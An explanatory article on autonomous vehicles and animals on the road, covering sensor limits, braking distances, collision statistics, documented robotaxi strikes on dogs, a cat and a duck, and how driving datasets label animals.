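# Animals on the road as a test of autonomous vehicle safety validation

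## Why are animals a hard case for driverless cars?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision. Before a company puts an ADS on public roads, it needs evidence that the system is safe enough. Gathering this evidence is called safety validation. Most of the evidence concerns cars, pedestrians and cyclists, which make up most of what a car encounters. Many kinds of animals are also on the road in large numbers, but developers have far less data on them.

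Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 90 km/h along an unlit two-lane road through woodland, an hour after sunset in October. A deer steps out of the trees 60 metres ahead and starts to cross.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Several sensors can detect the deer, but all of them have weaknesses. Cameras depend on light, so at night they capture little beyond the reach of the headlamps. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, works in the dark, but its beams spread apart with distance, so a slim animal far away may return only a handful of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and, from the shift in their frequency, how fast it approaches or recedes. A deer crossing at a right angle adds almost nothing to the speed at which the car approaches it, so its radar return resembles that of a signpost. Some cars also carry a thermal camera,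 which detects body heat.

Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects. Typically a neural network draws a box around each object and attaches a category and a confidence score. The categories come from the label set (or ontology), the fixed list that engineers train the system to name. If the list includes animals and the training data held enough deer, the network will probably box and label a deer correctly. Otherwise it may attach the nearest category it has, perhaps "pedestrian", or give a score so low that later stages discard the detection. Distance and vegetation make detection harder. Momin, Khan and colleagues (2026), who worked with pictures of deer from fixed wildlife cameras in Norway, say in *Hjort-YOLO* that cluttered natural backgrounds and the animals' varying apparent size reduce accuracy. Both problems also apply to a car on a forest road.

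Tracking software then links the detections from one moment to the next to work out the deer's speed and direction. In some designs, the track restarts when the deer's label changes, and the motion history is lost.

The software must then predict where the deer will be in two or three seconds. For a pedestrian, it can use kerbs, crossings and the habits of other pedestrians. For a deer, even the advice to human drivers is contradictory. The German police force Polizei Mönchengladbach, in *Wildlife accidents*, recommends dimming the headlights, because dazzled animals usually stop. The US insurer State Farm, in *How likely are you to have an animal collision?*, suggests flicking the high beams, because that may make the animal scurry away. Both may be right, depending on the animal and the night. An ADS has to allow for a deer that freezes in the lane and for one that bolts, possibly back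 the way it came. It also has to allow for other deer close behind, which State Farm warns about too.

The planning software computes a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and the control software converts them into brake pressure and steering angle. Some developers train a single network to do several of these jobs, but the system still has to do each one.

A driverless car keeps moving while it detects and classifies an animal. At 90 km/h, it covers 25 metres every second. If it begins full braking half a second after the first usable sensor reading, it travels 12.5 metres before braking. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a fair value for a dry road, it then needs 25² / (2 × 7), or about 45 metres, to stop. It therefore stops after about 57 metres, just short of a deer 60 metres ahead. If the software delays braking by another half-second while it switches its label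 for the deer between "pedestrian" and "unknown", the car has only 35 metres left for braking and hits the deer at about 42 km/h, unless the deer has moved.

### What the developer has to show

A deer on the road is an easier problem for driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking or lane keeping, because these features need a supervising driver. If the software misses the deer, the driver is still responsible for braking. An automated driving system (ADS) has no supervising driver, so its developer must handle the cases that the maker of an assistance system can leave to the driver.

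Limiting where driverless cars operate does not keep them away from all animals. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which its developer designs it to drive. A company can leave unlit rural roads out of the ODD, which puts the deer encounter above outside it. But cities have dogs, cats, raccoons and the occasional coyote, and driverless taxis have had collisions with animals there as well.

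Driverless cars must handle many animals besides deer. State Farm ranks the animals in US collisions in this order: deer, rodents, unknown, dogs, raccoons, cattle, cats, turkeys, coyotes, hogs. "Unknown" ranks third because in many cases nobody established what the car had hit. Fatal crashes also involve a range of species. A review of 147 of them in nine US states in 2000–2002 found that deer accounted for 77 per cent, and the remaining 34 or so involved cattle, horses, dogs, bears, cats and opossums, among others. Engineers call this pattern a long tail, meaning many kinds of object and event that are each rare but that cars collectively meet regularly. A developer who solves the problem of deer still has about a quarter of the fatal cases left, spread across species that may each appear only a few times in the data.

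A related term, out-of-distribution (OOD), describes an input that is unlike a model's training data. This is different from being absent from the label set. A deer can have its own label and still be OOD if the training pictures show deer standing side-on in daylight and this one is running head-on towards the car in the dark, half hidden by a crash barrier. Conversely, a system whose only animal label is "animal" has no specific label for a llama, but the llama may look enough like the animals in the training data not to be OOD.

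The developer gathers the results of all this work in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its ODD. Some regulators require one. For the woodland road, the claim might be that the car avoids large animals at night, or at least brakes enough to prevent serious injury. The evidence might be track tests with a dummy deer, simulations and a record of real encounters. The weak point is the step from evidence to claim. Fifty successful stops for a dummy deer are good evidence that the car will stop for deer of that size moving in that way, but the developer has to argue in the safety case how far the results apply to a moose or a loose horse.

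### How many collisions, and who counts them

*Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year In The US* (Potter, October 2026) reports the most recent national total for the United States, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. From 2020 to 2024, police recorded an annual average of 353,800 crashes involving animals, with 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths. Nearly half of those killed were motorcyclists. The total leaves out crashes that were not reported to police, such as when a driver hits a raccoon and drives on.

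*Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), the annual tables of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, gives a lower death toll of 210 for 2024. The IIHS average over the five years covered by the AAA study is about 200. Both organisations use federal crash data, so the gap is probably due to their different definitions. IIHS counts a death only if striking the animal was the first harmful event in the crash. The plan for the AAA study, AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026), also includes vehicles that crash after trying to avoid an animal. This difference matters for driverless cars because an ADS could swerve around a deer, hit a tree and kill its passenger. The narrower count would exclude that death even though an animal led to it.

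Insurers record many more animal collisions than the police do. State Farm estimates over 1.6 million claims in the United States between July 2025 and June 2026, more than four times the yearly police figure. Estimates of the total cost are rougher. *AAA* (WGMD, 2025), a radio station's summary of the motoring association's figures, gives a figure of $10 billion a year, from 2.1 million deer crashes with 440 deaths. The same summary gives just over 1,900 deaths in all animal-related crashes for the ten years to 2023. That is about 190 a year, which is hard to reconcile with 440 from deer crashes alone, so the $10 billion is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

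German motor insurers paid €1.2 billion for around 276,000 collisions with wildlife in 2025, or about €4,400 per repair, according to figures from the insurers' association GDV reported by BÖRSE ONLINE. These figures cover only insurance claims, so they exclude deaths and uninsured damage. *Wildunfälle in Deutschland* (2017), an older press release from the German motoring club ADAC, put deaths at up to 20 a year and injuries at about 2,500. *A New Roadway Eventual Obstacle Detection System Based on Computer Vision* (Gonzalez-de-Soto, Mora and colleagues, 2020) still cites a 1990s estimate for Europe, excluding Russia, of 507,000 collisions, 300 deaths and 30,000 injuries a year. Germany alone now reports more than half that many collisions, so the European estimate is probably well out of date.

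### Harm to people and harm to the animal

Nearly all of these numbers measure harm to people and their property. Harm to the animal is a separate quantity, and the two are far apart in size. Jagd Österreich (2026), the umbrella organisation of Austria's hunters, puts the country's wildlife accidents at about 75,000 a year and the wild animals that die in them at about 65,000. In 2025, 374 of the accidents injured a person, or roughly one in 200. Hunters have a stake in the subject, but police data from a rural German district show much the same proportion: Polizeirevier Stendal (2026) recorded 1,524 wildlife accidents in 2025, of which 0.55 per cent caused human injury. (The US police figures, with 14 injuries for every 100 crashes, look very different, presumably because American drivers report mainly the serious ones.)

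Even the Austrian count covers only collisions that somebody noticed. *Intelligent Systems Using Sensors and/or Machine Learning to Mitigate Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions* (Nandutu, Atemkeng and Okouma, 2022) mentions a South African survey that found 470 dead animals in four weeks. Birds were the most common, followed by reptiles. Running over a lizard doesn't damage a car and its passengers feel nothing, so the collision won't appear in any crash database.

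A collision with a moose or a cow harms both the animal and the people involved, so a test that checks only whether the car avoided contact covers both harms. With a cat, protecting the animal can endanger people. Hard braking may save the cat but cause a motorcyclist to hit the car from behind, while driving on protects the people and kills the cat. A safety case that counts only injuries to people can meet all its own criteria without considering cats. Whether that is acceptable is a question of values that better detection will not settle.

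### Why animals make a good stress test

Animals are a minor hazard when measured by human deaths alone. They account for 210 of the 39,254 US road deaths that IIHS lists for 2024, about 0.5%, so a developer with a limited test budget has good reason to put pedestrians first.

Animals are useful for validation because the overall risk of hitting one is known, but the full range of cases cannot be listed. Safety engineers worry a great deal about hazards that nobody thought to list, which are hard to study because most of them, such as a mattress on the motorway, have no decent statistics. Animal collisions do have them. State Farm estimates a US driver's chance of hitting an animal at 1 in 145 over a year, and at 1 in 46 in West Virginia. A company therefore cannot claim that it had no reason to expect animals on the road, though it cannot fully predict which kinds will appear or test every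 species in every posture.

Animals vary in size, shape, posture and movement. A cat can be below a sensor's field of view, while a moose's body is so high that only its four thin legs are at bumper height. Deer bound and cattle walk slowly, and an animal may also be lying down or grazing with its head out of sight.

Animals also ignore the rules that make other road users predictable, and Polizei Mönchengladbach adds that animals cannot judge a vehicle's speed. Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues use this irregular behavior to identify animals with a roadside camera system that switches on a warning sign for drivers. The system uses no training data. It classes a moving object as an animal if its path is irregular or if it wanders in and stops, and as a pedestrian if it moves slowly along the road. The designers concede that the "pedestrian" may be an animal or a branch in the wind. They also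 chose to accept false alarms, in which the obstacle is absent or harmless, in order to miss fewer real obstacles. That choice is reasonable for a warning sign, but a car that brakes hard for a drifting branch may cause a crash.

Polizei Mönchengladbach warns that game crosses the road especially at dusk and in the early morning. A Texas study cited by Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues found that most collisions with both domestic and wild animals happened in the first and last hours of the day, when cameras often have little light. More than 40 per cent of the US crashes in the AAA study happened between September and December, when deer breed, but IIHS found the most deaths in July to September, perhaps because more motorcyclists are out in summer. A test programme based on crash counts would therefore concentrate on autumn and give too little weight to the months with the most deaths.

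Finally, the species on the road vary by region. In Spain, wild boar and roe deer account for 79 per cent of reported accidents with wildlife, according to Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues. A boar is low, dark and compact, and looks little like an American deer. Volvo ran into this problem early, when a detection system its engineers had designed with moose in mind struggled to detect kangaroos in Australia, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*.

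## What has happened when driverless cars met animals?

Most documented collisions between driverless cars and animals involve robotaxis (driverless taxis) in American cities, partly because US rules require their operators to report crashes. Most of these collisions involve Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi fleet and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

A driverless car can hit an animal because the sensors miss it, or because the software detects it and then loses track of it, wrongly predicts where it will run, or rates it as not worth braking for. Everything may also work correctly, but the animal appears too close for any car to stop. Each fault needs a different fix, but for some of the best-known cases the public evidence does not show why the car hit the animal.

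### Animals that ran out in front of the car

Around midday on 21 May 2023, a Waymo Jaguar was driving itself through San Francisco's Produce Market neighbourhood at about 23 mph (37 km/h). A small dog, off its leash, ran out of a homeless encampment and into the road from behind a parked vehicle, and the car hit and killed it. Waymo said the software had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). The safety driver behind the wheel did not see the dog coming. The state's crash report lists the dog under property damage.

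Waymo then reconstructed the encounter in simulation, compared its software with NIEON, the company's model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired, and concluded that the crash was unavoidable. This is plausible because, with the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier for the deer, a car at 23 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, and a dog coming out from behind a parked vehicle can easily be closer than that. The car probably hit the dog only because it had too little time to stop. But all the evidence comes from Waymo, and its statement left out the distance at which the car first detected the dog. Simulating the last few seconds also doesn't establish whether 23 mph was a sensible speed past an encampment with loose dogs.

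Federal crash data include more cases of this kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects operators' crash reports, and Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes them individually. An early example, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), describes a collision in Phoenix that May. A Waymo had passed two parked vehicles and was merging back at 20 mph when a "domestic animal" came out from in front of the second vehicle and hit the side of the Waymo.

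In two reports on Platform Aeronaut, Waymo described similar incidents in Austin in September 2025, both on narrow streets with cars parked along both kerbs. In one, at 11:34 pm, an animal that appeared to be a cat came out from behind a parked vehicle in front of a car travelling at 26 mph. In the other, at 2:45 am, the car was travelling at 16 mph and its front right tyre hit the animal.

On faster roads, a car can hit an animal even when no parked car hides it. In January 2026 a raccoon ran in front of a Waymo doing 49 mph (79 km/h) in Del Valle, Texas, at 3:02 am. The car slowed but still hit it, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report. In May 2026 a deer ran out from the right in Burlingame, California, at 1:03 am, and Platform Aeronaut lists the Waymo's speed as 48 mph. A car needs about 44 metres to stop from that speed.

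A Waymo car collided with a domestic animal in daylight in Los Angeles the same month. According to Waymo's report, available from Platform Aeronaut, the animal ran into an intersection at 1:15 pm in front of the car, which was travelling at 28 mph. Waymo wrote that the car "slowed to yield", which could mean anything from a touch on the brakes to an emergency stop. Without the distance at first detection, nobody outside the company can tell whether the car braked as hard as it could or braked late.

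Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and that September one of its cars hit a dog. For months the public knew little more than the speed, 27 mph, because Tesla had redacted most of its crash reports, as TechSpot noted at the time. In March 2026 Tesla refiled the report with the narrative unredacted, and the version on Platform Aeronaut is more detailed than any of Waymo's reports. Just after 1 pm, the dog ran into an intersection from the right as the car approached a green light. The car slowed and steered left. The dog kept coming, and the car slowed further and moved left within its lane. The dog then struck the underside of the front right bumper and was pushed into the path of a van. It reappeared behind the van, ran off, and turned back towards the street.

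The car probably detected the dog, because it made two adjustments before contact. The software either misjudged where the dog was going or judged it correctly but slowed the car when it should have stopped. Tesla's narrative mentions no intervention by the safety monitor in the car. The form lists the car's movement as "Stopped", but its narrative has the car continuing forward.

In December 2025, a dog entered a road in Phoenix, and a Waymo began slowing and moving into the rightmost lane to yield to it. The Waymo and a passenger car travelling behind it then collided. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* classes the outcome as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The following driver may have been at fault, but the Waymo would not have been slowing there without the dog. Anyone who counts animal strikes in the federal data will probably miss this crash, because the collision was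 with a car.

### The cat under the car

At about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a liquor store on 16th Street in San Francisco. The car had stopped outside to pick up passengers and was driving off. KitKat, who seems to have been well known in the neighbourhood, died that night. Three days later Waymo told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

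Two witnesses gave the site a different order of events. They said that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walked underneath it and headed for the pavement. The right rear tyre hit him as the car left. If Waymo's version is right, KitKat's death resembles those of the animals that ran out too late for a car to avoid them, but the witnesses' account would mean that the car had plenty of warning.

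The New York Times published surveillance footage on 5 December. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), Ghanamma's repost of a Daily Mail article, describes a bystander crouching near the front of the car and trying to coax KitKat away from the tyre. The cat moves further underneath, and then the car pulls away. The footage as described supports the witnesses and makes "darted under" a poor account of what happened.

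Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, had by then told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it. She said it could not detect him once he went under the bumper, because robotaxis have no sensors on their undersides, where dirt would soon block them. A person who watches a cat walk under a car knows that the cat is still there. Even very young children have this understanding, which psychologists call object permanence. Cummings says the cars lack it because they have no memory, so whatever goes underneath is "forgotten about immediately".

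Tracking software does have some memory and can keep track of an object through short gaps, such as when a van blocks the view. But engineers have to decide how long the software should keep an object that no sensor can find. An object that disappears at the car's own bumper is probably still there, but if the software drops it after a second or two, the way ahead looks clear. The best explanation of KitKat's death is that the software lost track of the cat in this way, although Waymo declined to share its video and has not described what its software did.

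The failure may have had other causes. Ahmed Banafa, a lecturer at San Jose State University, thought that Waymo had probably not trained the car properly for an animal in front of it. The seven seconds do not rule this out, because the car was already stopped for its passengers, so staying put is no evidence that it had detected anything. A driver who saw a bystander bending down at the front bumper would probably wait, or get out and look, even without having noticed a cat. If the bystander was in the sensor data and the planning software treated the way as clear once the person moved back, the car's decision-making also failed.

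The blind area under the car can also endanger people. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet at 7 mph. Scott Moura, a professor of civil and environmental engineering at Berkeley, told Mission Local that the lack of sensors underneath appeared to be a factor in both that crash and KitKat's death. Cummings thought Waymo had paid too little attention to the details of the Cruise crash and called the cat's death "100 percent foreseeable". KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, also wanted sensors under the cars, telling KQED (2025), "That could have been a child in front."

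KitKat's death is also a reason to be cautious about Waymo's accounts of the other cases. Outsiders could check the company's account of KitKat's death against video, which contradicted the timing Waymo gave. The public mostly has to rely on Waymo's account in the cases where an animal reportedly ran out at the last moment.

### A dog and a duck already in the road

Five weeks after the KitKat incident, a Waymo hit a dog near the corner of Scott and Eddy streets in San Francisco. Accounts of the date vary, but 30 November 2025 fits the evidence. Ghanamma gives that date. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* puts the collision at around 8 pm on a Sunday, and 30 November was a Sunday. The federal report on Platform Aeronaut puts it at 8:17 pm in November. The dog was small and off its leash. Ghanamma, citing the broadcaster KRON4, reports that it suffered severe pelvic injuries and that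 its family had it put down. The city's animal control agency told KTVU that it had heard the same but could not confirm it.

Nobody outside Waymo knows why the car hit this dog. In its federal report, Waymo said the car was travelling at 20 mph and that its front right made contact with a "domestic animal" in its lane. Waymo did not say where the dog came from, as it had for the animals in Austin, Los Angeles and Del Valle, or whether the car detected the dog or braked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts an incident database with an entry titled *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns*. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the deaths of both the cat and the dog to a failure to detect them, but this is a guess in the dog's case.

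A passenger wrote on Reddit that the dog "was rolling around in the street", but KTVU's quotation does not make clear whether he meant before or after the collision. If he meant before, the dog was in plain view and the car, which needed only about 10 metres to stop, either failed to detect it or detected it and did not brake. If he meant after, he was describing an injured animal, and the dog could have run out at any moment before the collision.

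His account is more useful on what happened after the collision. The car kept going while his children cried and his wife screamed, and he tapped at the screen without finding a way to stop. He wasn't sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but he thought one would have reacted differently to a bump followed by a car full of screaming people. After the KitKat collision, Cummings had asked whether the car registered that it had struck something, whether it alerted a remote operator, and what that person did. If the animal in Phoenix or San Francisco had been a toddler, those questions would matter at least as much as the ones about detection.

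A duck killed in Austin is a clearer case, because it was not moving. On Tuesday 31 March 2026, a Hyundai driven by the software of Avride, a company testing self-driving cars in the city, ran over the duck near Mueller Lake Park. According to Avride's federal report, on Platform Aeronaut, the car was traveling at 15 mph at 8:07 am when it approached a duck "lying down in the road" and continued straight ahead. The duck died and the car was undamaged. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a post by Lewis Pierce, a resident, who wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". He also accused it of running a stop sign, which Avride denied after checking the vehicle's data.

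A car travelling at 15 mph can stop in under 7 metres, so it probably had time to stop for a duck lying in the road in the morning. The sensors may have missed the duck because it was small and low. The software may have detected it but classified it as harmless debris. Or the software may have classified it as a bird and predicted that it would fly off, as human drivers assume pigeons will. Avride's description of the duck does not show which of these happened, because the company wrote it afterwards and may have relied on recorded video.

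A human could have prevented this collision. Audacy's *Avride reroutes self-driving cars after killing duck near park in Austin* confirms that a safety driver was aboard, and Pierce said the person in the driver's seat had no hands on the wheel. The driver may not have seen the duck, or may have made the same assumption about birds. Either way, a safety driver is a weak safeguard against small obstacles when the software gives no sign of trouble.

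Avride called the event a "wildlife collision" and paused testing on the roads around the lake, according to Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026). The pause protects the ducks at Mueller Lake, but the software would presumably treat a duck elsewhere the same way. NHTSA has since opened an investigation of Avride's system based on 16 crashes, one with an injury. The agency describes the problem as changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid vehicles or objects in the roadway. The duck would count as an object in the roadway.

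### Tesla's closing time

In early October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Explaining why the cars still stop at night, Musk wrote that Tesla was mainly trying to avoid running over pets that are hard to see in the dark: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." The service ran from 6 am to midnight when it opened, so its hours are still shorter than at launch (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla’s robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*).

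Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, which need light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and its fleet runs around the clock. Musk has long dismissed lidar. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes him arguing that same week that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when the software works directly with the light reaching each sensor. He may be right about what is possible, but for now Tesla's robotaxis stop running at 11 p.m.

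The early close may have other causes, such as staffing or low demand. If Musk's explanation is true, Tesla was sensible to restrict the cars' ODD after finding a weakness. That weakness probably extends beyond pets, because a camera system that struggles to detect a grey cat on asphalt may also struggle with a dark tyre or a person lying in the road. NHTSA is already investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, the company's driver assistance software.

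Tesla's closing time also distorts any comparison of the two companies. KitKat died at 11:40 pm. The two Austin animals, the Del Valle raccoon, and the Burlingame deer were all hit between 11:34 pm and 3:02 am. Platform Aeronaut lists another Waymo animal crash at 11:18 pm, reported in July 2026. Under its current hours, Tesla would have had no robotaxis on the road at any of these times.

### Do driverless cars hit more animals than people do?

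About a week after the post on kittens, Musk said in a livestreamed interview that Waymos were "like pet destroyers" and that "they do run over a lot of pets". Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*, reported the remarks on 12 October, along with a promised Tesla update for detecting animals at night. Musk claimed that Tesla had solved the problem, but according to Ghanamma he gave no date for the update and no data on how well it works.

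Ghanamma also cites NHTSA data in which Waymo reported at least nine animal crashes between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them involving domestic animals, and Tesla reported one, the Austin dog. Tesla's lower count does not show that it is better. Popa puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin at about 17 in August 2026. Tesla also had supervised robotaxis during the year, so the ratio of miles is unknown, but if Tesla drove a tenth as far as Waymo, its one crash would give it a slightly higher rate per mile.

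Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder because their numbers come from different kinds of reporting. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) explains that NHTSA's Standing General Order, introduced in June 2021 and revised in April 2025, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with an ADS. Wiacek's analysis for NHTSA counts any crash in which the ADS was engaged during the 30 seconds beforehand, even if a human took over at the last second. The federal reports can include very minor crashes, such as Avride's collision with a duck, in which no people were hurt and the car was not damaged.

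A person who runs over a duck doesn't have to file a report, and the collision usually goes unrecorded. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* cites estimates that about 60 per cent of human crashes with property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, are never reported to police. For collisions with cats, the share must be close to 100 per cent. Mission Local says human drivers in the US probably hit over a million animals a year, and Cummings, a critic of Waymo, says that people hit and kill pets "all the time".

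The robotaxi count is also incomplete, because a company can report only the strikes it knows about, and a car may not detect that it has run over a squirrel. Passengers and neighbours report some of the missed strikes on cats and dogs, but they are unlikely to report one on a squirrel.

The available figures allow only a rough estimate of the crash rate. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet has grown quickly, so if we assume that 150 million of those miles fell in the last year, nine animal crashes would be one per 17 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and State Farm estimates 1.6 million animal claims, or one per 2 million miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars would hit animals about an eighth as often per mile as human drivers do.

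That ratio deserves little weight. The insurance claims come largely from deer on country roads, where Waymo hardly drives, and this makes human drivers look worse. The claims also leave out nearly every cat and duck, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger. With only nine events, chance matters too, and the underlying figure for the year could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17.

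Waymo's published safety comparisons do not measure harm to animals. The latest, covering the 271 million miles, reports that its cars had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo (2025) publishes the underlying crash lists and benchmarks, but the comparisons cover only injuries to people and airbag deployments, so a collision that kills a cat does not count unless it also injures a person or deploys an airbag. When KTVU asked about the dog on Scott Street, Waymo pointed to its much lower rate of injury-causing crashes, which does not include injuries to dogs.

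Independent work has the same limit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. In the underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) name differences in crash reporting as a main difficulty. To make the comparison fair, they kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This filter is right for measuring danger to people, but it excludes most collisions with small animals.

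Some of Waymo's advantage over human drivers probably extends to animals. A system that brakes quickly for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van should also brake quickly for a dog, if it detects the dog. The advantage may not extend to a duck lying flat on the road or a cat under the bumper. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Waymos hit fewer dogs per mile than people do on the same streets, but that guess is much less safe for cats. The data don't support Musk's charge, nor would they support a claim by Waymo that its cars are safer for pets.

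A fair comparison of strike rates would need to define a strike the same way for driverless cars and human drivers, and include strikes that leave no mark on the car. For human drivers, this would require video from dashboard cameras in taxis or delivery vans, or regular counts of dead animals along the same streets. The comparison would also need mileage broken down by street and hour, because a fleet that runs through the night encounters more raccoons than commuters do. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage.

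A count of encounters would be even better. A car that meets 500 cats and hits one has a much better record than a car that meets five and hits one, but each collision produces a single crash report. Robotaxis record their surroundings continuously, so their operators could count every animal the software detects and search the video for some of those it missed. They could publish that count with the distance at which each animal was first detected and any injuries to people that resulted from braking or swerving, such as the one in Phoenix.

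## What do the training data contain about animals?

A car may drive over a duck in broad daylight because its perception network learned little or nothing about ducks. A network learns to detect objects from recordings in which people have marked and categorized each object by hand. Companies keep most of their recordings private, but several companies and universities have published datasets for researchers. These usually come with a benchmark, an official test that scores competing networks on the same recordings. A dataset can label animals but leave them out of its benchmark. The table shows how six widely used datasets treat animals.

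| Dataset | Labels that cover animals | Does the benchmark score them? |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None | No |
| BDD100K | None | No |
| Cityscapes | "Dynamic", shared with bins and luggage | No |
| nuScenes | "Animal" | No |
| Waymo Open Dataset, boxes | None | No |
| Waymo Open Dataset, camera pixels | "Ground animal" and "bird" | Yes |
| Argoverse 2 | "Dog" and "animal" | Dogs only |

### Datasets that leave animals out

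KITTI, a 2012 dataset from Karlsruhe, is the oldest of the six. According to Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogues datasets, its categories are car, van, truck, tram, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist and "misc", plus "don't care". BDD100K, from New York and San Francisco, has ten categories covering vehicles, people, traffic lights and signs. The main part of the Waymo Open Dataset has bounding boxes only for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

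Cityscapes consists of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German. Its annotators gave every pixel a category (segmentation) instead of drawing boxes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) lists animals in a category called "dynamic", together with movable rubbish bins, buggies, luggage, chairs and tables. The benchmark treats this category as "void" and ignores it. A person on horseback counts towards the score as a "rider", but the horse presumably does not count. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, all the recordings come from daytime, so they also miss the hours when many animals cross roads.

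The company nuTonomy recorded the nuScenes driving dataset in Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, list "animal" among its 23 categories. They selected scenes with rare categories such as animals, and the caption of their first example scene begins "Ped with pet". For the benchmark, however, they merged similar categories and removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which excluded animals, wheelchairs, strollers, ambulances and debris.

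*The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) also removed the animal category because animals occur infrequently in driving. It compared networks on nuImages, a related collection of still pictures. A score based on a few dozen examples would be very noisy, but without published results for animals, nobody can tell whether networks are getting better at detecting them.

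### Datasets that include them

The former self-driving company Argo AI designed the Argoverse 2 dataset partly to test rare categories. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) labels 30 categories and scores the 26 that have at least 6,000 boxes each, including dogs. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* defines a dog as any member of the canine family, so a coyote should count as one. py123d's *Argoverse 2*, the documentation of a software library for driving data, also lists a general "animal" label, which is not among the 26. Cats, deer and raccoons presumably fall under that label.

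Wilson and colleagues list dogs among the categories that their network detected poorly "despite significant amounts of training data". Over all 26 categories, the network had a mean score of 0.18 for average precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real objects that a network finds with the share of its detections that are real. By December 2022 the best of the other entries they list had reached 0.46, but that figure is also a mean over the categories, so it doesn't show whether detection of dogs improved.

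*Waymo Open Dataset* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents pixel labels for 100,000 of Waymo's camera images in 28 categories, including "ground animal" and "bird". Only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists are labelled as individuals, so two dogs side by side form a single patch of "ground animal", and researchers cannot use the labels to follow one of them from frame to frame. The 23 categories in Waymo's lidar labels include no animals.

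Two other datasets cover a wider range of roads. Mapillary Vistas, which collects street images from around the world, separates birds from ground animals. According to *CLEO* (2024), Vistas has grown from 66 categories to 124. The India Driving Dataset has a category for animals, which are common on Indian roads. In *IDD* (2018), Varma, Subramanian and colleagues expanded the label set beyond that of Cityscapes and arranged it in four levels, so researchers can train on broad or narrow categories. *On Generalizing Detection Models for Unconstrained Environments* (2019) gives 15 categories for its box-detection task.

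Datasets that give numbers count bounding boxes rather than individual animals, which makes the data look more varied than they are. Argoverse 2 has a box for every object ten times a second in 15-second recordings, so one dog that stays in view throughout produces 150 boxes, and 6,000 boxes could come from just 40 dogs. The true number of dogs is probably higher, because most leave the picture sooner. Still, even a few hundred dogs give a network few breeds to train on, and few examples of dogs running or lying down.

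There is even less data for predicting how an animal will move. Wilson and colleagues list pets among the road users whose movement a car should forecast, but their benchmark scores only forecasts for vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's motion dataset has 103,354 recordings but labels only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Neither benchmark tests whether a network can predict that a dog will keep running across an intersection, as a dog did in Austin before Tesla's robotaxi hit it.

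### What a network learns about an unlisted animal

These label sets are closed, meaning that the network can only choose from the list. If the list has no category for deer, the network cannot label an animal as a deer, even if deer appear in 200 training pictures.

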